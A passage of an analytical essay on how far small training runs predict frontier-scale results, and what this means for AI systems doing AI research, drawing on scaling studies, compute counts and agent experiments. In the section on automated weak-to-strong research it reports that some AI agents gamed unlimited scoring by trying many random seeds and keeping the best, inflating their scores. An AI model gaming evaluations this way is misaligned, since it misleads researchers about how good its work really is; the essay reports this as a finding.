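If the team tests only at x = 1 and then trains at x = 10,000, it will choose A and need 2.4 times as much compute to match the loss B would have reached. More small runs would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. If the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, A will look better about 76% of the time when the team runs each recipe once, and practically every time when it averages 100 runs of each.

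Runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 would show B's deficit shrinking from 0.100 to 0.040 to 0.002. A still wins at all three sizes, so only the trend suggests that B might win at larger ones. One run of each recipe at every size takes as much compute as 111 small runs of each. If identical runs vary by 0.008, about what an earlier study found for a language model with 300 million parameters, the fall from 0.100 to 0.002 is about six times its standard error. If they varied by ten times as much, the team would need 100 times as many runs to see the trend equally clearly.

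B's deficit can shrink even if the curves never cross. If B's loss were 2 + 1.1x^−0.10, for example, the deficit would shrink from 0.100 to 0.079 to 0.063 but never reach zero. The team could tell the two cases apart by dividing B's distance from the floor by A's. That ratio stays at 1.10 in this example, but falls from 1.10 to 1.05 to 1.003 in the original one. However, this requires knowing the floor, which small runs measure poorly. The crossing point is also very sensitive to small errors. Changing the 1.1 in the original formula to 1.2 moves it from 117 to about 9,100.

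### How often small runs pick the winner

To measure how often small runs mislead, researchers must also train large models on the options they would normally reject. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for the choice of training text in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 datasets with different sources and filtering, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

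Comparing small runs of 150-million-parameter models, about the size of Nanochat, identified the right dataset in about 80% of pairs. Each run takes roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, because both the model and its training text are smaller. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for ranking ideas, 80% accuracy gives about 81% of the improvement that perfect foresight would, so small runs are a very efficient way to choose datasets at this range of sizes.

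The hit rate depended on the test used to compare the models. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small runs predicted consistently well with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

How the researchers scored the small models also mattered. A tiny model gets few hard questions right except by luck, so its accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its training data. But the probability it gives to the right answer may already be rising. When Magnusson and colleagues used those probabilities, small runs predicted the winner more than 80% of the time on several tests, including two of programming, with 0.01% of the compute. Results on two mathematics tests remained almost unpredictable. A laboratory that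 stored only accuracy scores would have lost much of the useful information from its smallest runs.

Some of the wrong predictions are due to noise, since the results of identical billion-parameter runs could vary with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Others are due to trends that really do cross. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from chance variation.

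The 80% applies to a roughly sevenfold increase in model size. If each further sevenfold increase weakens the agreement between small and large models by the same factor, which is a guess, the 150-million-parameter models would pick the better dataset for a 44-billion-parameter model in about 68% of pairs. The percentage would be higher if rankings change less as models grow, which they might.

Predicting a large model's score is harder than predicting which of two large models will score higher. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing data on how test scores change as pretraining loss falls. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. On some tests, larger models do worse. A record that a change added two points to a small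 model's score may therefore be little help in predicting how many points it would add to a large one.

### Gains that grow with compute

Small experiments can identify the better design but greatly understate its advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which took larger runs. Extrapolating the trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77.

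Most of the other improvements they tested, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word position, each saved less than a factor of two in compute. The combined saving from changes made to transformers since 2017 was about the same at every size tested, so researchers can judge such changes correctly from small runs. But in a reconstruction of progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grew with compute. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets, and changing how developers divided compute between model size and data saved a further factor of 3.7.

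Small experiments did mislead the field about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from scaling experiments that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text as compute increased. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later studies traced the disagreement to choices that distort results for small models most, such as how to count parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate and whether to retune settings at each size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well in the range Kaplan tested and diverge beyond it. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

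The larger numbers in this reconstruction are extrapolations from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its gap with the transformer. The transformer was ahead even in their smallest comparison, so a team using small runs would have chosen it anyway. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones, though they did not find one. The more realistic danger is that a team with fifty ideas and enough compute to test six at large scale drops the most valuable idea because its gain in small runs looks ordinary.

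*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how small experiments can mislead. In its formula C = min(A, T) × T, C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Suppose a discovery raises A from 10 to 100. At T = 10, C is 100 with or without the discovery, so it appears worthless. At T = 100, the discovery raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but no number of runs at T = 10 could reveal this.

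The same work suggests that researchers may have found mostly improvements that work at large scale because their compute was growing. If so, their findings are weaker evidence of which improvements exist. AI systems that searched at small scale might find many that work at that scale, though these would not necessarily help the largest models.

### When poor tuning looks like poor transfer

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that when small models are unreliable guides to larger ones, most of the problem is poor tuning. Other researchers have concluded that models with fewer than 100 million parameters are inherently unreliable. Lourie's team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, fitted a trend to the best results at each size, and checked it on models of up to 268 million parameters. No trend was visible with four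 combinations per size, but it was clear though imprecise with 64 and accurate with 256.

Small models need so much tuning because few of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range about 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. Researchers are therefore most likely to reject a good method because of poor tuning when they test it on the smallest models.

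Tuning every method this thoroughly conflicts with spreading a million runs over many short sweeps. If a fair test of a method takes 256 combinations at each of three sizes, or 768 runs, a million runs can test only about 1,300 methods. Each test would teach a much better lesson than a hasty comparison, but there would be few of them. A smarter search than random trials and good starting guesses could raise the number.

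Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The original 2017 design put the layers after each block of computation (post-norm), while later designs put them before (pre-norm). A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. In 2020 a theoretical analysis largely settled the matter in favour of pre-norm.

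The researchers trained 1,535 models at three sizes, using about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster with size over the range they tested. But the same records supported opposite choices for a larger model, depending on what the researchers assumed about the floor. They predicted that post-norm would eventually win beyond the tested sizes if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same floor. They chose pre-norm because it was better where they had data and less sensitive to its settings. That agrees with current practice, but they knew the accepted answer beforehand, so this was not a blind test.

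The method applies only to changes in the model. It compares designs by loss, which works because models trained on the same text tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal. This no longer holds when the text changes, so a laboratory choosing between datasets has to rely on test scores, which are less predictable.

### Ladders and learning rates that transfer

A scaling ladder is a series of training runs at increasing sizes, with rules that set the learning rate, batch size and other settings at each. The team fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size it intends to train. Magnusson and colleagues used a ladder developed for OLMo, a family of open language models. Their basic method predicts a test score in two steps:

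L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts loss L from compute C. E is the lowest loss the curve approaches, and α sets how fast the loss approaches it. The second equation converts loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve, which starts near the score from guessing, rises as the loss falls and then levels off. The other letters are constants the team estimates from its runs.

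A ladder of model sizes can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, which results from a single size can't. Yet none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried picked datasets better than comparing small models of one size with the same total compute. The team has to estimate several constants for each curve from noisy results, and errors in those constants distort the prediction more the further the curve is extended. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted curves to different samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged widely far from it.

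They recommend using a few widely separated sizes and holding back the largest to check the prediction. In their experiments, tuning settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the fitted curve's squared error on the largest models, and gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the error by 98%.

The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, the number of units in each layer, and this can spoil a comparison. Each unit adds up signals from the units in the layer before it. With the widely used optimizer Adam, one training step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. These changes tend to push a unit's output in the same direction, so the total change in its output is roughly proportional to its number of inputs. Doubling the width without adjusting the learning rate therefore makes each step change the network's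 internal signals about twice as much, and training may become unstable.

In 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called the maximal update parameterisation. It makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to width, and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. A team can then tune a single base rate on a narrow model and use the formula to convert it for every other width. For example, a best rate of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.00025 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. Another approach is to find the best learning rate at several sizes and extend the trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues think many such methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings.

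These methods prevent a good recipe from losing at large scale only because the team carried over an unsuitable setting, such as the learning rate. But in the example of A and B, the curves would still cross even if both recipes had perfect settings at every size.

### Training an agent on cheap runs

A learner might do better than a fitted curve by studying how the best choices shift between small and large experiments. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this. They built LLMConfig-Gym, a collection of stored results where an agent proposes settings and receives the recorded score within seconds. They describe it as holding more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. About 4,000 of those hours came from their own runs, and the rest came from open datasets.

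A million GPU-hours yielded far fewer than a million outcomes, mainly from about 10,000 evaluations of network designs, 3,700 pretraining runs and 460 fine-tuning runs. Some of the network-design scores are estimates from a statistical model. The increases in scale between training and testing are also modest.

| What the agent chooses | Cheaper experiments, for training | More expensive experiments, for testing |
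|---|---|---|
| Network design | Medium-sized models in the style of GPT-2 | Large ones in the same style |
| Learning rate and batch size in pretraining | 60 to 537 million parameters, 2 to 8 billion tokens | 215 to 537 million parameters, 20 billion tokens or more |
| Settings for reinforcement learning | 3 billion parameters, 256 training questions | 3 billion parameters, 768 or 1,536 questions from other datasets |
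| Mixture of fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |

Only the data-mixture task goes up to 7 billion parameters, and the longest pretraining runs all use models with fewer than 0.6 billion. The reinforcement-learning task varies which questions are used and how many, but not the model size.

The agents were two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Each read the best settings from smaller experiments, then had one to five tries at a larger one. Guo and colleagues first trained the agents on examples of reasoning that led to the best settings. When an agent never found those settings by itself, they showed it the answer and had it write a continuation that reached that answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded good choices on every try, so one lucky guess would not earn the full reward.

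The measure of success was regret, which is 0 if the agent finds the best known settings and 1 if it finds only the worst. The untrained Qwen3-4B had an average regret of 0.247. Training on the reasoning examples lowered this to 0.144, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 0.190. The two together lowered it to 0.035.

The trained agents had lower regret than every method they were compared with, at every number of tries. The other methods included random search, older systems that learn from past tuning runs, and much larger language models, such as GPT-5, that had no special training. Reusing the best settings from the smaller experiments also did worse than the agents. So the best settings had changed from those in the smaller experiments, and the agents had learned something about how they change.

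In one example, the agent had to choose a learning rate for a model with 537 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text. Before its own training, the agent reasoned that more text calls for a higher rate and picked the highest one available, 0.0055. After its training, it also considered that larger models need lower rates and picked 0.00195. The result was 0.67% better. Regret compares a choice only with the other available options, so a large fall in regret can correspond to a small improvement in the model.

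Some tasks were also easier than an open-ended search. In a sample prompt for the data-mixture task, the agent could try five of the 16 listed mixtures, so picking at random would find the best one 31% of the time.

Transfer weakened when the small experiments were fewer or favored the wrong settings. With only about a fifth of the data-mixture experiments, the agent had noticeably higher regret, though still less than NAP, one of the older systems. In a harsher test, Guo and colleagues trained both systems on reinforcement-learning experiments whose best settings were the worst in the final test. NAP's regret rose to about 0.43. The language-model agent also got worse, but it recovered quickly once the training data included experiments that were not reversed. With the full set, its regret was about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for NAP.

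These results support premise 4 for tuning decisions over modest increases in scale. The agent can learn a trend, such as lower learning rates for larger models, and apply it to sizes it hasn't seen. But it learned this from experiments that already showed the trend. In the harsher test, it recovered only when it saw some experiments whose results supported the right answer, and a laboratory that has run only small experiments may have none.

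### From small models to production

Anthropic has tried to transfer a complete research idea from small models to larger ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the AI safety problem of teaching a strong model a task using a weaker model's error-prone labels. People may one day face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

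The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, and some exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. The final score may therefore be somewhat too high. The best method also worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics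 and programming. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained judgement, which was poor for programming.

The researchers then tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. They used one that had scored 0.78, rather than the one that had scored 0.97. It estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong and corrects them. In production it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise.

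Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's initial preferences between replies, which were too weak in the production data to correct the labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between two letters. Because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once, the trial can't show that size was the cause. It also tested only one method, once. Still, the agents had found a method that worked well for a particular model and dataset, and their scores didn't show which conditions it needed.

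It's also unclear how much taste matters when experiments are cheap. The agents in the project made faster progress when the researchers gave each of them a different, loosely described direction to explore. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it's debatable whether such work needs taste or just diversity. At about $22 per agent-hour, a team can afford to try many directions and keep whatever works. It can't afford to do that with large training runs, where it most needs to pick good directions beforehand.

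The researchers propose training later agents on the logs of these agents, which contain every dead end. But they also report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough, and might work on stronger ones. An agent trained on those logs could learn to avoid these ideas even on models where they would work, unless some of its records came from larger runs.

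## How few frontier-scale outcomes there are

Companies have trained so few models near the largest compute budgets that no person or AI can have learned from many such outcomes. Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks models by training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Its mid-2025 table lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The version below groups them by developer and by year of announcement, which Epoch's table doesn't give.

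| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 | 2 | None |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 3 | Claude Opus 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | Grok-3 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Seven others | 1 | 8 | 1 | None |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 11 | 2 |

Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. GPT-4.5 may also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The table lists 6.4 × 10^25, but in a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per processor, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations.

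The count has grown since. The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI page that lists data from July 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

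These totals rise partly because a fixed threshold gets easier to reach. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run of 10^26 FLOP soon stops being one of the largest. Epoch AI also counts the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three, though recent years have been higher and Epoch's middle projection reaches 11 a year by 2030. At three a year, the whole industry would produce 30 such outcomes in a decade, the same number that people often assume for one scientist's career when they contrast it with AI.

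### Released models and actual runs

The models in Epoch's table don't correspond exactly to training runs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have separate rows, but they may share a pretraining run, since Epoch thinks both build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Llama 4 Behemoth has a row although Meta was still training it. The table also omits models that companies trained but never revealed. Epoch thinks the largest models usually become public, but a run that a company abandoned because it went badly would be among the most informative and the least likely to appear.

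Developers often don't publish enough to calculate a model's compute. Epoch AI then infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In Epoch's wider database, an estimate labelled speculative may be 30 times too high or too low. For some later models, outsiders can do little more than guess. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, includes a guess that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute.

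A machine would learn little about research choices from the compute figure alone. It would also need the recipe, the alternatives the team considered and the test results that led to the final choice, and companies publish even less about these. For a study of how long training takes, Epoch AI found only 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest when published and had an estimated training time.

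### What one run costs

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, or 145 days on 100,000 H100s, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The same hours would produce about 5.3 million experiment records at the average of 65 hours each. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took fewer hours, 246 million, and cost $490 million. Those hours would still produce 3.8 million records.

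Even the richest companies could repeat such a run relatively few times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. If OpenAI had used all its R&D compute for runs of Grok 4's size, it could have finished about 22 a year, enough for about 11 comparisons between a run with some change and a run without it.

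Companies spend most of their R&D compute on work other than the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of those runs with R&D spending on compute.

| Company | R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
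| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation may differ because processors sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. The OpenAI figure relies on press reports and on Epoch AI's assumption that the company spreads its research compute costs over two years.

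This division partly helps the argument from numbers. At $2 per H100-hour, the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would have bought 2.3 billion hours, enough for about 35 million records of average size. Some of that money pays for what Epoch calls derisking runs, which are tests that prepare for a final run. These may be large enough to provide better evidence about frontier-scale choices than anything in the public collections, but outsiders don't see them.

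### The missing twin

A new frontier model usually differs from the last one in its data, architecture, optimizer settings and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. To learn what one of those changes contributed, its developer would need a second training run that was identical except for that change. For Grok 4, a second run would cost another $490 million, which a company would rather spend on a better model.

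Suppose a new recipe contains 20 changes whose effects add up, and the team's uncertainty about each effect has a variance of 1. The run can show only their total. Even if the team could measure that total exactly, the variance for each change would fall only to 0.95, because the other 19 could account for the same result. To measure the total, the team also needs to know what the old recipe would have scored with the same compute, and nobody has run the old recipe with that much.

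Outsiders can conclude little from one large training run such as Grok 4's. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. The data could also have been worse, or the extra pretraining could have improved the model little. Only training otherwise identical versions of Grok 4 with different algorithms or different data would tell these explanations apart.

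Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because their models differ in even more ways than one company's successive models do. The large runs are also a selected sample. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, says a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits to a long pretraining run. Options that looked bad in small tests therefore never get a large run.

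### What a large run still yields

One large run can test many forecasts made from smaller runs. If a team fits a curve to its small runs and predicts a loss of 1.80 for the large one, a result of 1.83 shows that something in the recipe didn't scale as expected, but doesn't show what it was. Over several generations of models, the team would learn from the sizes of these misses how far to trust its curves.

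Failures can give more specific information. If training becomes unstable at a size where the curves predicted no trouble, the team can check which layers went wrong first and what had just changed. It may then fix the fault and continue from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. One clear failure disproves the belief that a setting is safe at every size.

Checkpoints also make partial twins possible. A team can restart training twice from the same checkpoint, changing the data or the learning rate in one copy. If the restart comes 95% of the way through a run like Grok 4's, each copy takes about 17 million H100-hours, a twentieth of the full run's compute. The comparison can only test changes to the last stretch of training. Testing choices made at the start, such as the architecture, still requires a full twin. Even a thousand checkpoints from one run are not independent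 outcomes, since they share a recipe and a history.

### An exchange rate between small and large outcomes

Because small runs sometimes rank methods wrongly, extra small runs on a question eventually stop helping. Let θ be the true effect of a change at frontier scale. Suppose that its true effect in small runs is θ + b, where b is the amount by which the small scale misleads. For some changes b is positive and for others negative, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. If each small outcome also has random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n small outcomes misses θ with variance

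τ² + σ²/n

Averaging reduces only the second term, because every small run on the same question shares the same b. The average of k large outcomes, each with noise of standard deviation 1, misses θ with variance 1/k. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of large outcomes that the small ones are worth:

k = 1 / (τ² + σ²/n)

The table uses τ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Small outcomes on one question | Variance of the miss | Worth in large outcomes |
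|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.250001 | 4.0 |

A million small outcomes on one question are worth about four large ones, and the first hundred are worth nearly as much. The limit applies to each question separately, so a laboratory that spread a million small outcomes evenly over 10,000 questions would have the equivalent of 3.8 large outcomes on each.

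Small runs still provide far more information per H100-hour. Measuring the effect of one change requires comparing two runs, so four large outcomes require eight frontier-scale runs, or about 2.8 billion H100-hours. A hundred small comparisons, each with two runs of 65 H100-hours, provide almost as much information in 13,000 H100-hours. But adding more small comparisons can't reduce the error that remains.

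The ceiling of four depends on the assumed noise, because it is the variance of a large outcome's noise divided by τ². If two large runs with the same recipe gave nearly the same score, so that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the ceiling would be 0.0625/0.25, or a quarter. Any number of small comparisons would then be worth at most a quarter of one large comparison.

To tell which case applies, the team has to estimate τ, which requires methods tried at both scales. For each method, the team subtracts the large-scale result from the small-scale one. With plenty of small runs, these differences have variance τ² + 1, so subtracting 1 from their measured variance gives an estimate of τ². If τ is 0.5, then τ² is 0.25, but with ten methods the standard error of the estimate is about 0.59, more than twice τ² itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.125 would take about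 200 methods, each with its own comparison at frontier scale. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, ten methods would give about the same precision.

A learner could instead measure τ between two affordable scales, as Magnusson and colleagues' models of up to a billion parameters would allow. Extending that estimate to larger scales requires assuming that τ grows in some regular way, and the evidence for that assumption also comes from small runs. A learner can also reduce τ by noticing that small-run predictions for certain kinds of change, such as new optimizers, tend to err in the same direction, and correcting for it.

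### Yesterday's frontier

Training runs that once strained a company's budget become routine within a few years. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. A larger Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A company that devoted such a site to experiments could have hundreds of outcomes a year at 2023's frontier scale.

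GPT-4 took about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's compute, so the compute for one run of Grok 4's size would cover 12 comparisons at GPT-4's scale, with two runs in each. Outcomes at GPT-4's scale should be less misleading than those from tiny models. If τ were 0.25 at that scale (another invented figure) and the noise were still 1, the 12 comparisons would be worth about seven large outcomes on the same question, and would take half the compute of one. For an important choice, a lab would probably learn more from a dozen experiments of this size than from another hundred thousand small ones.

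The largest training runs also keep getting larger. At fivefold growth a year, a run of GPT-4's size falls from a twenty-fourth of the largest run to less than a hundredth in one year, and prediction errors may grow with the gap in scale. An AI would always have plenty of outcomes from runs at the scale of a few years ago, but very few that show what works at the scale of the next model.

### Whether post-training eases the limit

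Post-training has been much cheaper than pretraining, so developers can repeat it more often. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. At that ratio, the price of one pretraining run would cover 100 post-training runs, or 50 paired comparisons. Every run could start from the same finished base model, and the two runs in each pair could differ in a single choice, so each run would have a matched run for comparison, which pretraining runs lack.

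These comparisons are at full size, so they answer questions about that base model without the small-scale error. They can also inform valuable choices. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason improved post-training so much that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch thinks this is why GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding even though OpenAI trained it with less compute. OpenAI's most important decisions that year may therefore have concerned a model well below the largest size.

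But post-training took little compute mainly because companies did little of it. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch expected such growth to reach the limits of the total compute budget in not much more than a year. Post-training also needs many experiments, which take more time and compute on larger models. Epoch argues that OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because it had neither the time nor the compute for enough experiments on one the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but if it's right, even one of the best-funded laboratories had too few post-training outcomes at its own largest scale.

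A hundred post-training runs on one base model also form a single group. They can show which reward or data mixture suits that model, but the next base model may respond differently. That difference acts like b in the exchange rate. More runs on the old model can't remove it, so there is again a limit to what they can teach, though perhaps a higher one. They also can't show which architecture to pretrain.

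### People lack these outcomes too

The scarcity of frontier-scale outcomes limits the machine's advantage but doesn't give people one. Suppose 30 such outcomes exist and a senior researcher has worked closely on five. A machine with complete records of all 30 would have six times as many, a far smaller lead than 33,000 to one. Since companies guard their records, a machine at one company might have only the same five as the researcher. The advantage would then go to whichever learns more from each outcome.

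People have the advantage of knowing the history behind their own runs, and those who change employers take some of that knowledge with them, but not the logs. A machine could read every log and message from a run that each person saw only part of. It could also check its expectations against far more small and medium-sized experiments than any person could remember. By the exchange rate, these experiments are worth only a few large outcomes on each question, but that is a large gain where there would otherwise be none.

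How well people make these choices is unknown. If Kahneman and Klein are right about when intuition can be trusted, people should do badly, because they get little practice, feedback takes months, and nobody can tell which decision caused the result. A machine could therefore surpass them at frontier-scale choices and still make many of those choices badly.

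## How taste builds up in people, organisations and forecasts

A company rarely relies on one person's experience when deciding on a large training run. Sourbut says that taste builds up in teams as well as in individual researchers, so it is fairer to compare an AI system with a whole research organisation than with a single career. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers who have each finished 30 projects, giving them 30,000 project outcomes in total. At 26 runs per project, an AI system with a million runs has the equivalent of about 38,000 projects. That is about 1,300 times as many as a single researcher has, but only 1.3 times as many as the company has.

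The figure of 30,000 counts each joint project once for every team member. If four people worked on each project, the company would have seen 7,500 different outcomes, and the machine would have seen about five times as many.

### Sharing inside an organisation

The company's researchers share only part of what they learn, and they share it slowly. They hear about a colleague's result in a meeting, perhaps months later and without the details, and some of what the colleague learned is tacit. The table is based on the assumption that each researcher keeps everything they learned from their own projects and picks up some fraction of what everyone else learned.

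| Fraction of colleagues' lessons that reaches a researcher | Project outcomes one researcher can draw on | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,300 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 640 to 1 |
| 1% | 330 | 120 to 1 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 13 to 1 |
| All | 30,000 | 1.3 to 1 |

People don't need to know everything themselves if they can find the right person to ask. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 researchers have run a project that bears on a new proposal. Someone who asks three colleagues at random has a 6% chance of reaching one of them, and would have to ask roughly 34 for a 50% chance. Someone who knows the company well would do much better.

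Copies of a model can share records directly. When a developer trains the model on new records, every copy benefits, and between training rounds any copy can search the others' logs. But a prompt holds only hundreds of records, so the search has to find the right ones. The logs also lack any reasons that nobody wrote down.

Copies also think more alike than people do. The nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training soon converged on a few directions when they chose their own. A thousand copies might therefore produce fewer separate lessons than a thousand people. People's projects overlap too, and the amount of overlap matters a lot. If the 30,000 projects form 3,000 lines of work with ten projects each, and outcomes within a line have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as about 5,500 independent outcomes. That is more than the 3,990 in the earlier example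 of a million runs in 2,000 sweeps. If the whole staff works on only 200 lines with the same correlation, the 30,000 projects provide as much information as about 400 independent outcomes.

Sourbut doubts that a company can improve its taste much by hiring. He thinks it would need unusually sharp people and a structure that pools what they learn, and that even then, doubling a top team's taste would be very difficult.

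### Taste as a stock that wears out

Career totals count a lesson from 20 years ago as if it were new. Sourbut instead treats taste as a stock, like a factory's machinery. People add to it by observing experiments, either directly or through textbooks and conversations. It loses value as they forget and, in a fast-moving field, as research moves away from the conditions they learned about. He describes this in words. The following equation is one way to formalise it, and is not his own:

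dS/dt = ηr − δS

Here S is the stock of taste, r is the number of outcomes the learner sees per year, η is how much they learn from each, and δ is the rate at which the stock loses value. In his longer essay, *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut says that research production depends on throughput, how much general insight researchers get from each experiment, and how well they choose experiments. Throughput corresponds to r and insight per experiment to η, while S helps determine how well they choose.

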